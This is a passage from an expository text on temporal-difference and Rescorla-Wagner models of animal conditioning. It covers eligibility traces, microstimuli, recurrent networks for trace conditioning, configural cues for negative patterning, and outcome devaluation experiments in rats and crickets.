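Sutton and Barto ran a series of simulated experiments on a version of the model with an eligibility trace. All of them used the same settings, with steps of a twentieth of a second and a discount factor of 0.95 per step. Sutton and Barto chose these so that the effect of the interval between CS and US would roughly match data from rabbits, so the match on that point is a fit and not a prediction. The other results are more informative:

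| Simulated experiment | Result in the model | Agreement with animals |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition, then extinction | Quick change at first, then levelling off | Partial: animals often start slowly |
| Conditioned inhibition, then each stimulus alone | The inhibitor stays inhibitory | Yes |
| A second stimulus fills the gap before the US | The first stimulus learns faster and gains more | Yes |
| An earlier stimulus overlaps a later one | The later stimulus learns less | Yes |
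| Second-order conditioning, one stimulus after the other | Value rises, then fades over 50 trials | Yes |
| Second-order conditioning, both at once | Strongly negative value | No |

Sutton and Barto's model corrects a mistake that the Rescorla-Wagner rule makes about conditioned inhibition. If an inhibitor has a strength of −1 and the experimenter presents it alone with no US, the Rescorla-Wagner rule gives an error of 0 − (−1) = 1, so the inhibition should disappear. In animals it persists. Sutton and Barto removed the error by setting any negative total prediction to zero. This change doesn't involve time and could be added to the Rescorla-Wagner rule just as easily.

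The next two results in the table do depend on time. When a stimulus fills the gap between an earlier stimulus and the US, it gains value quickly, and some of that value transfers back to the earlier stimulus, as in second-order conditioning. When an earlier stimulus overlaps a later one, it weakens conditioning to the later one, even though the later one is closer to the US. Egger and Miller had reported this second effect in 1962.

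In a longer chapter published in 1990, Sutton and Barto made the interval between CS and US one of the main tests of the model. Balkenius and Morén used Sutton's own code to reproduce the chapter's simulations, but when they changed the second-order procedure so that the two stimuli overlapped, the model produced inhibition. A rival model by Harry Klopf had the opposite problem, producing second-order conditioning in the experiment Klopf had used but not in Sutton and Barto's. Balkenius's own model handled both, but it treated trace and delay conditioning as the same thing. The fifth model in the comparison, by Nestor Schmajuk and James DiCarlo, computes its error by comparing the prediction only with the US, and it produced no second-order conditioning. It still learned better about the first stimulus when a second one filled the gap before the US, so this effect is weak evidence that an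 animal is bootstrapping.

Sutton and Barto listed several things outside the model's scope, including learning about patterns of stimuli, changes in attention, and the form and timing of the response.

### An earlier stimulus that weakens a trained one

Most of these simulations reproduced results that psychologists already knew. One new prediction came from an earlier model that Sutton and Barto published in 1981. They wrote that they had not realized at the time how surprising the prediction was.

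Suppose a rat has learned that a light comes on just before food. The experimenter now adds a tone that starts before the light and stays on until the food arrives. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the light should block the tone and keep its own strength. In the TD model, the tone gains value each time the light comes on, because the prediction rises at that moment and only the tone was present beforehand. When the food arrives, the tone and light together predict more than the food is worth, so both lose value. On the next trial, the tone regains its lost value when the light comes on, but the light does not regain its own.

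The settings are the same as before, with a light worth 1, food worth 1 and one step of tone before the light. After 20 trials, the tone's value has risen to 0.77 and the light's has fallen to 0.47. With more training, they settle at 0.9 and 0.1. The light loses most of its value even though it is a perfect signal for food throughout.

Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham (1987), in *Temporal primacy overrides prior training in serial compound conditioning*, tested this with rabbits, which close a third eyelid when they receive a brief shock near the eye. Their first experiment used 32 rabbits in four groups of eight. Two groups first had four days of training, at 60 trials a day, with a half-second stimulus that ended in shock. All four groups then had twelve days of training with another stimulus added before that one. For half of the rabbits, the added stimulus lasted two seconds and overlapped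 the original. For the others, it lasted half a second and ended one second before the original began. Tone and light swapped roles for half the rabbits in each group.

The trained stimulus did lose its power. When Kehoe and colleagues presented it alone, rabbits in the overlapping condition responded on about 77% of trials at the start of the second stage and about 53% later on. But responding also fell in the condition with a gap, from 81% to about 40%, and the 1981 model had predicted no fall there. Kehoe and colleagues suggested that the new stimulus leaves a trace in the animal that lasts beyond the stimulus itself. A second experiment, also with 32 rabbits, varied the gap and included a group that continued with the original stimulus only:

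| Second stage | Responding to the trained stimulus, end of first stage | Responding to it alone, end of second stage |
|---|---|---|
| No new stimulus | 93% | Above 90% |
| New stimulus, no gap | 75% | 8% |
| New stimulus, one-second gap | 83% | 49% |
| New stimulus, two-second gap | 90% | 81% |

The group with no gap had learned less well to begin with, but its five rabbits that had learned well also dropped, from 92% to 13%. The loss was smaller with longer gaps, as expected if a fading trace of the new stimulus competes with the old one. This strongly supports the more surprising half of the prediction. The Rescorla-Wagner rule and the attention theories of the time gave no reason to expect a reliable signal to lose strength it already had.

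The results fit the other half of the prediction, that the new stimulus would escape blocking, less well. With a gap, pretrained rabbits never responded to the new stimulus on more than 20% of trials, while rabbits without pretraining reached 42%. With overlap, the difference was only about eight percentage points. Kehoe and colleagues cited other experiments with similar results and concluded that partial blocking of an earlier stimulus is reliable. They thought a slower learning rate for second-order conditioning might explain it, since the new stimulus would then gain value from the trained one more gradually.

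By the end, the rabbits in the group with no gap responded on 92% of trials with the full sequence, but on only 5% during the new stimulus and 8% when the old one came alone. A model that adds up the values of separate stimuli has trouble explaining why the rabbits responded so much more to the sequence than to its parts. Timing may explain the low figure for the new stimulus, because conditioned responses tend to come shortly before the US, but it doesn't explain the figure for the old one. Kehoe and colleagues suspected that the rabbits had learned about the combination as a separate stimulus.

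### Simultaneous and backward pairings

The TD model produces second-order conditioning only if the new stimulus comes before the trained one. If tone and light start and stop together, the rise in prediction when they come on does not raise the tone's value, because the tone was absent one step earlier. When they go off without food, both lose value, which is the same wrong prediction the Rescorla-Wagner rule makes. Starting the tone one step before the light hardly helps if they still go off together. On the first trial, the tone gains 0.09 when the light appears and loses about 0.1 at the end.

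In animals, second-order conditioning also occurs with simultaneous stimuli. Sutton and Barto knew this and suggested that the animal then learns two links, from tone to light and from light to US, which lie outside their model. Some evidence for this came from Rescorla, who had found that extinguishing the first-order stimulus abolished the response to the second-order one after simultaneous pairings but not after sequential ones. So a stored value may explain second-order conditioning with sequential stimuli, and a chain of associations may explain it with simultaneous ones.

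TD(0) does worse when the new stimulus follows the CS instead of preceding it. Cole, Barnet and Miller (1995), in *Temporal encoding in trace conditioning*, trained rats with a CS that ended either immediately before the US or five seconds before it. They then presented the CS followed by a new stimulus, without the US. In TD(0) the new stimulus can't gain value, because nothing of value follows it. The rats did learn about it, and the five-second gap weakened responding to the original CS but strengthened responding to the new stimulus. This makes sense if the rats had learned when the US was due, since after training with the gap, the new stimulus came just before that time.

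The order of events in the first stage of training also matters. *Higher-Order Conditioning With Simultaneous and Backward Conditioned Stimulus* (Prével and Krebs, 2021) reviews experiments in which the first-order stimulus came at the same time as the US or after it. Such a stimulus does not predict the US, and animals respond to it weakly or even come to treat it as a signal that the US is absent. On the TD account, it therefore has little or no positive value to pass on. Yet when Robert Barnet, Ralph Miller and colleagues then presented a new stimulus before it, animals responded substantially to the new one. In one experiment, the second-order response was stronger after backward training than after ordinary forward training. Another study found the effect after few or many backward trials, but less of it after an intermediate number.

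Prével and Krebs think the animals had learned a map of events in time. If the US has come just before the light, and a tone later comes just before the light, the animal can infer that the tone and the US belong at about the same moment. This resembles model-based learning, in which the learner stores what leads to what and works out values when it needs them. But a standard model-based formula doesn't solve the problem, because it multiplies the probability that the light follows the tone by the value of the light, which still has none. The learner would have to carry forward an expectation of the US itself, and Prével and Krebs say nobody has worked out exactly how.

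### Links between stimuli

Honey and Dwyer describe more direct evidence that animals learn how stimuli are related, as well as what value each one has. When a sound regularly comes before a light in a particular place, and neither leads to anything important, rats that hear the sound turn towards the place where the light will appear. A TD model learns nothing from this procedure because no value changes during it. Sensory preconditioning, in which two neutral stimuli are paired before one of them predicts a US, poses the same problem for TD models.

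Another clue is the form of the response in an experiment with pigeons that were both hungry and thirsty. One lit key signalled food and another signalled water, and the pigeons pecked harder at the key for food. A new key then came on before each of these, and the pigeons pecked the two new keys with equal force. A single number for value can explain the different pecks at the original keys only if food was worth more, but then some of that difference should have passed back to the new keys. A simple chain from new key to original key to food or water should also have carried the difference back.

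Honey and Dwyer's model, HeiDI, forms links in both directions between the events on a trial. During second-order training, the new stimulus gains a positive link to the trained one and a negative link to the missing US. The balance between these two links determines how the new stimulus affects behaviour, so the model can produce either second-order conditioning or inhibition. Their simulations mixed these trials with trials on which the trained stimulus led to the US. Weak stimuli ended up as inhibitors, while strong ones produced larger and longer-lasting second-order conditioning. Honey and Dwyer knew of no experiment that had tested this while measuring more than one kind of response.

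## Trace conditioning and the memory that bridges the gap

Temporal-difference learning passes value back from each moment to the one before it, so it needs something at each moment to attach the value to. Second-order conditioning provides this because the light comes on just as the tone ends, but trace conditioning leaves a gap with no stimulus between the cue and the outcome.

Suppose a light comes on for one step, five empty steps follow, and then a food pellet worth 1 arrives. If the model's only feature is whether the light is on, it predicts nothing during the gap, and the food produces an error of 1. TD(0) applies that error to the stimuli present one step earlier, but there were none. The light could gain value only from the error as it goes off, and that error is zero because no food arrives then and the next step predicts none. The light's value therefore stays at zero however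 many trials are run, even though rats learn this task. Adding a feature for the chamber hardly helps, because the chamber is always present and so predicts food equally at every moment.

### Eligibility traces

One remedy is to let an error reach further back in time. An eligibility trace is a number attached to each feature that jumps up when the feature is active and then fades:

**e(t) = γλe(t−1) + x(t)**

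Here x(t) is 1 if the feature is active at step t and 0 otherwise. λ, a number between 0 and 1, and the discount factor γ together set how fast the trace fades. Each value then changes by αδe instead of αδ. If λ is 0, the rule is TD(0) again. Sutton and Barto simulated trace conditioning, among other procedures, with this rule in 1987.

If γ and λ are both 0.9, the light's trace starts at 1 and falls to 0.81, 0.66, 0.53, 0.43 and finally 0.35 at the step before the food. With a learning rate of 0.1, the light therefore gains 0.035 on the first trial.

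With more training, the light's value settles at 0.35, below 0.59, the correct discounted value of food six steps away. Once the light has some value V, the prediction rises to V when the light comes on and drops back to zero when it goes off. No food has come by then, so the error is −V. The trace is still at its full strength of 1, so the light's value falls by 0.1 × V. When the food arrives, the value rises by 0.1 × 0.35. The loss and the gain balance when V is 0.35. With λ at 1, the value would settle at the correct 0.59, but a trace that fades so slowly also gives more credit to everything else that happened recently.

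The rule roughly reproduces the effect of gap length. The light's value settles at 0.12 if the food comes 11 steps after the light, and at about 0.015 if it comes 21 steps after. If the light instead stays on for all six steps until the food arrives, as in delay conditioning, its value settles at about 0.76 and gets there about five times as fast, provided the learning rate is small. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts no difference between the two procedures.

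The model gets the timing wrong, though. A rabbit that has learned to expect a puff of air blinks shortly before the puff. In this model the prediction is highest while the light is on and zero throughout the gap, when the response should come. The food also remains completely unpredicted, with an error of 1 on every trial. Rafiee, Abbas and colleagues (2020) explain in *From eye-blinks to state construction* that an eligibility trace is part of the procedure for changing values and adds nothing to the features the model uses to make predictions. To predict anything during the gap, the model needs a feature that is active then.

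### A feature for every moment

The simplest way to give the model a memory of the light is to assign a separate feature to each time step from the light's onset. The first feature is active when the light comes on, the second one step later, and so on. Modellers call this a complete serial compound because it treats the light as a series of separate stimuli.

TD(0) can now learn the task without an eligibility trace. The feature active just before the food is the first to gain value, and its value approaches 1. The preceding feature's value approaches 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and the light's own feature 0.9⁵, or 0.59. After training, the prediction rises from 0.59 to 1 as the food gets closer, and the food is no longer a surprise.

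The price is slow learning, because value moves back only one step per trial. The light's own feature gains nothing until the sixth trial. With a learning rate of 0.1, the two solutions compare as follows:

| Trials | Light's value, one feature with an eligibility trace | Light's value, complete serial compound with TD(0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
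| 100 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 200 | 0.35 | 0.59 |

Most models use both. The eligibility trace then speeds up learning without changing the final values, because the prediction no longer drops falsely when the light goes off.

The complete serial compound is hard to believe as an account of an animal's memory, because it amounts to a perfect clock that starts with every stimulus. If the food comes one step late, a different feature precedes it, and that feature has no value, so nothing the model learned about the sixth step helps with the seventh. The clock also has to run for as long as the longest gap. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a one-second gap needs 100 features for each stimulus, including stimuli that turn out to predict nothing. Rafiee and colleagues consider this implausible, given how many predictions an animal has to learn in its lifetime and how much their timescales vary.

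### Microstimuli

In 2008, Elliot Ludvig, Richard Sutton and James Kehoe proposed a less precise representation of time in a model of dopamine neurons, whose predicted activity also depends on how the model represents time. In their model, each stimulus leaves a single fading memory, and how far it has faded indicates how much time has passed.

In the model that Ludvig, Sutton and colleagues describe in *A computational model of hippocampal function in trace conditioning*, a memory trace jumps to 1 when the light comes on and then shrinks by 1.5% every hundredth of a second. This trace is a feature of the stimulus and is separate from the model's eligibility trace. Detectors cover the range from 1 down to 0. Each responds most strongly when the trace is near a particular height, so their responses peak one after another as the trace fades. A detector's output multiplied by the height of the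 trace is a microstimulus, and the learning rule gives each microstimulus its own value.

The blurring occurs because the memory trace fades more slowly as time passes. In the first tenth of a second, the trace falls by 0.14, from 1 to 0.86. A second later, it falls by only 0.03 in the same amount of time. All the detectors are equally wide, so the trace takes much longer to pass through the late ones, and late microstimuli are broader as well as weaker. The model can distinguish 50 milliseconds from 150 quite well, but not 1,050 from 1,150. If food comes slightly late, most of the same microstimuli are active, so what the model has learned still applies.

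Ludvig, Sutton and Kehoe (2012), in *Evaluating the TD model of classical conditioning*, compared the TD model under three representations that differ in how far learning about one moment carries over to others. At one extreme, a single presence feature treats every moment of the light as the same. At the other, the complete serial compound treats every moment as unrelated to its neighbours. Microstimuli fall between the two. The choice matters most across an empty gap:

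| Features | What the light learns across the gap | When the prediction is highest |
|---|---|---|
| Presence only, TD(0) | Nothing | Never rises |
| Presence only, with eligibility trace | Too little, and less the longer the gap | While the light is on |
| Complete serial compound | The correct value | Exactly when the food is due |
| Microstimuli | Close to the correct value, if the memory lasts long enough | Around the time the food is due, with some prediction left over afterwards |

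It is harder to quantify how well any of these matches animal behavior. In *CCNLab*, Bhattasali, Tomov and Gershman built a public collection of 30 conditioning experiments and scored three models by how closely their output followed the published data, with 1 as a perfect score. The TD model averaged 0.53 and the Rescorla-Wagner rule 0.27. But the collection does not yet cover timing effects, which Bhattasali and colleagues list among the gaps to fill, so the overall scores don't measure how well a model handles trace conditioning.

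### Simulated damage to the hippocampus

Animals with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, have great trouble with trace conditioning but usually little with delay conditioning. This pattern depends on the interval from the start of the CS to the start of the US. In rabbits, the damage makes little difference even to trace conditioning when the interval is about 300 milliseconds. It impairs delay conditioning as well when the interval is longer than a second.

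Ludvig and colleagues suggested that the hippocampus sustains the late microstimuli. To simulate hippocampal damage, they made the memory trace fade twice as fast. Half a second after the CS starts, the trace is at 0.22 instead of 0.47, and after a full second it is at 0.05 instead of 0.22. They simulated trace and delay conditioning at three intervals, with and without the damage, for 500 trials each. The CS lasted 50 milliseconds in the trace condition and until the US in the delay condition.

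| Interval from CS to US | Effect of damage on delay conditioning | Effect of damage on trace conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| 250 ms | Little | Little, apart from a slightly slower start |
| 500 ms | Minor | Substantial, especially early in training |
| 1,000 ms | Severe | No learning at all |

The undamaged model also responded less after trace than after delay conditioning, most clearly at the longest interval.

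The model's learned values show why the two procedures differ. In delay conditioning, the CS is still on when the US arrives, so the model puts a high value on its presence. That alone would make the model respond too soon, but large negative values on the early microstimuli hold the response back. Delay conditioning therefore mostly requires learning when not to respond yet, which takes only a short memory. In trace conditioning, the presence of the CS is of little use, so the model relies mainly on the late microstimuli, which the damage removes.

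Ludvig and colleagues designed the model with this pattern of damage in mind, so its success in reproducing the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Two further predictions are better tests. If the CS lasts three times as long as the interval from its onset to the US, the simulated results look just like those for trace conditioning, even though the CS and US overlap. Hippocampal damage should therefore impair this kind of delay conditioning as much as it impairs trace conditioning. If the damage comes after training, the surviving responses should come too early, because the remaining microstimuli now rise and fall faster. Some older experiments had found extra early responses in damaged animals, but Ludvig and colleagues knew of no rigorous test.

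### Who supplies the memory

In all these models the designer supplies the memory, and the learning rule only attaches values to it. The designer decided that a light would start a fading trace, how fast the trace would fade, and how many detectors would read it. When Rafiee and colleagues tested microstimuli on several intervals, they set the rate of fading for each interval according to its average length. A model set up this way can learn that food follows the light after a gap partly because the designer already knew how long the gap would be.

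Trace conditioning is one of the five features of unlimited associative learning. If the test is only whether a light gains value across an empty gap, a program of a few dozen lines can pass it. The program bridges the gap using only a number that shrinks over time, whereas psychologists disagree about whether people must be aware of how the stimuli are related to learn across a gap.

The program's built-in memory counts only partly against it, because a rat doesn't learn to have a hippocampus either. Evolution supplied it, and the rat attaches values to whatever its brain keeps active. The range of gaps that each memory covers is a more important difference. Rafiee and colleagues point out that animals need more training for longer gaps, but that there is no evidence that a fundamentally different mechanism takes over. The program's memory works only at a timescale that the programmer chose.

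### Networks that learn what to remember

A harder test is to leave the memory out of the model and see whether a network can learn to form one. The usual candidate is a recurrent network, whose units feed their activity back in at the next step. In principle, a unit's activity can then preserve a record of a light after it has gone off. Training the network to do this is difficult because a connection's effect at the time of the light may show up in the error only dozens of steps later.

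Two standard training methods deal with this in different ways. Truncated backpropagation through time stores the last T steps and works backwards through them, so it misses any cause more than T steps old, and the work grows with T. Real-time recurrent learning carries forward a running record of how each connection has affected each unit. It has no cut-off, but the work grows with the fourth power of the number of units, so doubling the units multiplies the work by 16.

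Rafiee and colleagues turned trace conditioning into a benchmark for these methods. The CS lasts four steps and the US two. The time from the start of the CS to the start of the US varies from trial to trial, and the next trial begins 80 to 120 steps after the US. Ten distractors unrelated to the US also appear at random. The most common appears about every 10 steps and the rarest about every 100. The learner has to update its prediction at every step, and its score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the true discounted sum of future USs.

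They ran each method for two million steps, or between 15,000 and 18,000 trials, and averaged 30 runs. The networks included LSTMs and GRUs, two designs with adjustable gates that control how long a unit holds on to its activity:

| Steps from CS to US | Microstimuli | LSTM and GRU, truncated training (T from 5 to 40) | LSTM, real-time recurrent learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 13 | Accurate | Accurate at every T | Accurate |
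| 14 to 26 | Accurate | Accurate only if T is at least 20 | Accurate |
| 20 to 40 | Accurate | Poor even when T is 40 | Accurate |

A simpler recurrent network without gates did well only at the shortest interval. A large network with random, fixed connections, in which only the output values could change, also did well only at the shortest interval. At the longest interval, its error was close to that of a model with presence features alone, which predicts almost nothing during the gap. A network can therefore learn to bridge the gap on its own, but the method that did so at every interval takes too much computation for all but small networks.

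Rafiee and colleagues also gave the recurrent networks a fading trace of each stimulus as an extra input, which supplied some of the memory missing from the networks' design. Of the fixes that needed little extra computation, this was the most effective. It greatly improved the networks with truncated training, which then did about equally well whatever the value of T.

### Remembering a pattern across a gap

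Their trace patterning task is harder still. On each trial, some of the eight CSs come on at the same time, and the US follows only if they form one of eight particular patterns, each with four CSs on and four off. Ten distractors appear at the same time as the CSs, and on 10% of trials the outcome is reversed. The learner has to work out which patterns predict the US and then, on each trial, remember whether one appeared until the US is due.

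Microstimuli failed at every interval here, because each one records the time since a single stimulus and none represents a combination. The recurrent networks did better, and real-time recurrent learning always outperformed truncated training. But after five million steps, no method made accurate predictions except at the shortest interval, which averaged 10 steps. Combining compound stimuli and trace conditioning, two of the five features of unlimited associative learning, was much harder for these programs than trace conditioning alone.

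Searching for useful memories by trial and error takes less computation. In *Learning Agent State Online with Recurrent Generate-and-Test*, Samani and Sutton (2021) used a program that starts with no memory features and generates its own. Each new feature is a trace of a stimulus or of another trace, and it fades at a random rate. The program is more likely to build features on signals that already contribute to its predictions. It regularly deletes features that contribute little, unless another feature depends on them.

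Traces of traces are useful because they peak late. If each trace fades by a tenth per step, the first is strongest immediately, a trace of it peaks about ten steps later, and a trace of that one peaks after about twenty. The later traces are also lower and broader, so the program can build something much like a set of microstimuli without anyone setting the timing. Over 20,000 trials with the same ten distractors, it learned accurate predictions for intervals of 10, 20 and 30 steps, using up to 100, 200 and 300 features respectively.

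For trace patterning, Samani and Sutton added a second kind of feature that turns on only when a particular combination of stimuli occurs. With six CSs and ten distractors, there were more than 43 million possible combinations, and the program could hold only 60 at a time. It still learned to predict the US after the right pattern and its absence after others. This was an easier version of the task, with one pattern instead of eight, no reversed outcomes and an interval of 10 steps, at which recurrent networks had also succeeded. The designers had also specified the form of the program's memories, though it learned what to remember and for how long.

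Recurrent trace units are designed to reduce the resources that real-time recurrent learning needs. Each unit holds two numbers, the coordinates of a point on a flat surface. At every step the unit turns the point around the centre by some angle, shrinks its distance from the centre, and adds the new input. The network learns both the angle and the rate of shrinking. If the angle is zero, the unit is an ordinary fading trace. A unit feeds back only into itself, so the record that the training method carries forward grows in proportion to the number of units rather than to its fourth power. Such a network would be less capable without the turning, which makes it as capable as a network in which every unit connects to every other, as long as the feedback is linear.

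Elelimy, White and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning*, compared trace units with GRUs on trace conditioning. When both had a budget of 15,000 arithmetic operations per step, the GRU had to use fewer units to look further back, and its error was larger than the trace units' however it divided the budget. Its error was still larger when it had as many adjustable numbers as the trace units, more computation, and a window of 45 steps, which was longer than any interval in the task. A closely related design, the linear recurrent unit, matched the trace units when it could use more computation. Learning to bridge a gap of a few dozen steps therefore no longer takes an impractical amount of computing, at least when a single CS predicts the US.

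These networks still learn slowly. Rafiee and colleagues note that animals learn to blink before a puff of air in a few hundred trials, while the methods they tested needed thousands. The comparison is not quite even, because a rabbit starts with a working memory for recent events and a recurrent network starts with random connections. Ludvig's model of the hippocampus, which had built-in memory and was tested without distractors, responded well within 500 trials at the shorter intervals.

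## Compound stimuli and outcomes that change in value

The trace patterning task was hard partly because the US depended on a combination of stimuli. The Rescorla-Wagner rule and TD learning have difficulty with combinations even without a gap before the US, because both rules predict by adding up the values of the stimuli present. They also have difficulty when the food changes in value, because they adjust a stimulus's value only when that stimulus has just occurred. Unlimited associative learning requires an animal to handle both combinations and changes in value.

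### Negative patterning

In negative patterning, food follows a tone by itself and a light by itself, but not the two together. An additive model would need V(tone) and V(light) each to be 1 and their sum to be 0, which is impossible, so more training can't help. If the three kinds of trial are equally common and the learning rate is small, the Rescorla-Wagner rule settles with both strengths at about a third. It then wrongly predicts twice as much food after the compound as after either stimulus alone.

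Counting the chamber as a third stimulus does not give a stable solution. All three predictions are correct if the chamber has a strength of 2 and the tone and light have −1 each, but the empty chamber would then predict a double helping of food between trials. Since no food comes then, the chamber's strength would fall again.

Yet *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* cites several experiments in which people and other animals solved the task. An animal might solve it by counting signals, since one means food and two mean none. *When is the Rat Retrosplenial Cortex Required for Stimulus Integration?* describes a way to check this. After rats had learned the task with a tone and flashing lights, the experimenters trained them on a third signal for food, then combined it with each of the original two. Rats should respond less to these new pairs if they count,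 but not if they have learned only that the tone and lights together mean no food.

### A feature for the combination

Wagner and Rescorla's own remedy was to add a feature, called a configural cue, that is active only when tone and light occur together. If the tone and light each have a weight of 1 and the configural cue has a weight of −2, the prediction for the compound is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule finds these weights without help. The combination becomes a conditioned inhibitor, because it never occurs on a food trial that could restore its strength. With a learning rate of 0.2 and repeated rounds of one tone trial, one light trial and one compound trial, the values change as follows:

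| Rounds | Tone and light, each | Combination | Prediction for the compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.34 | −0.49 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.52 | −0.89 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.74 | −1.41 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.96 | −1.91 | 0.01 |

A model that runs in real time also has to specify when a combination exists. In *SSCC TD*, Esther Mondragón and colleagues added configural cues to a temporal-difference model with a complete serial compound. Each cue lasts only as long as its stimuli overlap. If one stimulus follows another, the fading trace of the first combines with the second to produce a cue that is specific to that order. Among the problems that the model can solve and ordinary TD learning can't are these:

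| Problem | Followed by the US | Followed by nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Negative patterning | A alone, B alone | A and B together |
| Biconditional discrimination | A with B, C with D | A with C, B with D |
| Serial order | A then B, B then C, C then D, D then A | The same pairs in reverse order |

Adding strengths cannot solve the biconditional problem, for much the same reason that it cannot solve negative patterning. The two pairs that lead to food must together add up to 2 and the other two pairs to 0, although both totals contain the same four strengths. In the serial order problem, each stimulus comes first and second equally often and leads to food equally often, so only the order is informative. Animals learned it weakly over 21 sessions of 80 trials, and so did the model.

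These matches are weaker evidence for the model because Mondragón and colleagues adjusted the stimuli's learning rates to each experiment and judged the fit by eye. The model also learned the biconditional problem faster than negative patterning, whereas animals found the biconditional problem the hardest. So a configural cue is enough to solve these problems, but animals may solve them some other way.

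An experiment by Rescorla counts against the more radical approach of dropping the separate stimuli and giving each whole pattern its own feature. Animals received food after A and D together and after B and C together, but not after A and B together. They then responded more to C and D together, a new pair, than to either pair that had led to food. Adding the strengths of the parts predicts this, because C and D should have gained most of the strength. A theory based on whole patterns does not predict the stronger response, since the new pair only partly resembles each trained pair. Animals therefore seem to add up the parts and also learn about combinations, as the model does.

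A model that gives every combination of stimuli its own feature soon needs a very large number of features. Ten stimuli can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, and twenty can form 1,048,555. Each further stimulus roughly doubles the total, and distinguishing the order of the stimuli would add more. *Super and deepened-extinction in human predictive learning* limits the number by giving features only to single stimuli and pairs, so two cues and their setting need six features, three for the parts and three for the pairs. Twenty stimuli form only 190 pairs, but some problems depend on three stimuli at once. In *SSCC TD*, the design of the experiment determines which stimuli can form a serial combination, so the modeller has already made part of the selection. Samani and Sutton's program instead tried out random combinations and kept the useful ones. Multilayer neural networks learn such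 features from their errors, for example by developing a hidden unit that becomes active only when tone and light occur together.

### Stimuli the program has never met

A program with one input for a tone and another for a light can't learn about a buzzer, because the buzzer activates neither input and so there is no weight to change. At most, the chamber gains the value that the buzzer should have had.

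The programmer can add a third input, for a buzzer, with a starting value of zero. The buzzer then counts as a novel stimulus in Birch and colleagues' terms. But the program can learn about it only because someone anticipated buzzers, so the stimuli it can learn about are not nearly as open-ended as those the theory describes.

A better solution is to describe each stimulus by features that it shares with others. Pavlov gave a dog food after a luminous circle but not after a luminous square. At first the dog salivated at both, and with further training it salivated only at the circle. Suppose the circle activates a feature of its own and a feature for glowing shapes, and the square activates the same shared feature and one of its own. If only the circle is shown, always followed by food, until the model predicts 1, the circle's two features each have a strength of 0.5, assuming equal learning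 rates. The model then predicts 0.5 for a square it has never encountered, which is generalisation through the shared feature.

If circle and square trials alternate from the start, the rule corrects the mistake. The circle's own feature settles at 2/3, the shared feature at 1/3 and the square's own feature at −1/3, so the circle predicts 1 and the square predicts 0.

Shared features let a program respond to things its designer never listed, but the result depends on which features the designer chose. According to *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks*, psychologists never really discussed what counts as an elemental stimulus when they first applied the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Using a camera's raw pixels as features avoids the choice, because any picture activates some of them. But a pixel means little without its neighbours, so adding up pixel values fails at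 most recognition tasks for the same reason that addition fails at negative patterning. To learn about new objects, a program therefore also needs a way to learn about combinations of features.

### Food that loses its value

Suppose a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, so V(tone) is 1. In its home cage, with no tone, the rat eats the same food and is then injected with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After this happens once or twice, it avoids the food. The experimenter then plays the tone in the original chamber without giving any food. If the rat visits the food cup less than it otherwise would, it has adjusted to the food's lower value without experiencing the tone together with the devalued food.

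Neither classic rule can do this. The tone was absent in the home cage, so V(tone) is still 1 when the tone comes on at the test. The test has to leave the food out because giving the bad food after the tone would change V(tone). With a learning rate of 0.1 and the food now worth −1, V(tone) would turn negative after seven trials.

Panayi and Killcross (2018), in *Functional heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex*, ran a standard devaluation test. They trained rats for 12 days with two signals, each followed by a different reward. They then paired one reward with lithium chloride three times and the other with harmless saline. In the test, which included no rewards, rats with intact brains spent less time at the food cup during the signal for the reward paired with lithium chloride than during the other signal (F(1,41) = 7.33, p = 0.01). Because each rat had both signals,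 general sickness or low activity can't explain the difference.

Other rats in the experiment had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. They too had learned to avoid the spoiled reward, but their responses to the two signals did not differ significantly. *The Role of the Rodent Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex* reports the same pattern, with a significant effect in intact rats (p = 0.011) but not in damaged ones (p = 0.30). The damaged rats behaved much like a TD learner. After a brief reminder of the rewards, however, the damaged rats in Panayi and Killcross's experiment did respond less to the signal for the spoiled one. They might have worked out its new value, or they might just have been avoiding the cup where they had found the spoiled reward.

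Intact rats don't always adjust either. In the light-and-food experiment in *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency*, the overall reduction in responding was modest and just missed significance (p = 0.06). Keefer, Bacharach and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, found that whether rats adjust varies between individuals. In their experiment, a lever slid into the chamber for ten seconds before food arrived. Some rats, called sign-trackers, approached and handled the lever, while others went to the food cup or did some of each. After 17 sessions, the experimenters devalued the food by pairing it with illness. The sign-trackers responded as much as before, whereas the other rats responded less, even though both groups avoided the food equally.

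The method of devaluation also matters. When Keefer and colleagues let rats eat their fill of the training pellets just before the test, sign-trackers did respond less to the lever after 17 sessions, though not after five. They point out that a rat in this state needs little or no inference, because it is already full when the lever appears. A TD program could imitate part of the effect by multiplying all its values by a number for hunger. But the comparison was with the same rats after a meal of ordinary chow, and the effect was specific to the pellets. To reproduce that, the program would need to represent which food each signal predicts.

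Some insects also pass the satiety test. Mizunami (2021), in *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?*, reviews experiments in which thirsty crickets learned that a smell signalled water. Crickets trained with four trials no longer preferred the smell once they had drunk their fill. Those given four trials a day for three days still preferred it when full. Twelve trials in a single day did not have this effect, so the spacing of the training matters more than the number of trials. Mizunami proposes that a newly trained cricket responds only when neurons signalling the value of water are active, and that drinking silences them. After extended training, the smell triggers the response directly. If such a simple mechanism is enough to pass a satiety test, passing is weak evidence that an animal can reason about outcomes. Illness is a stricter test because the animal has to combine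 two things it learned at different times and places.

### Storing the outcome separately from its value

TD learning is model-free. It stores one number for the tone and keeps no record of whether that number came from food, water or anything else. A model-based learner stores that the tone leads to food and, separately, what food is worth. When the tone comes on, it multiplies the two:

**V(tone) = probability of food after the tone × present worth of food**

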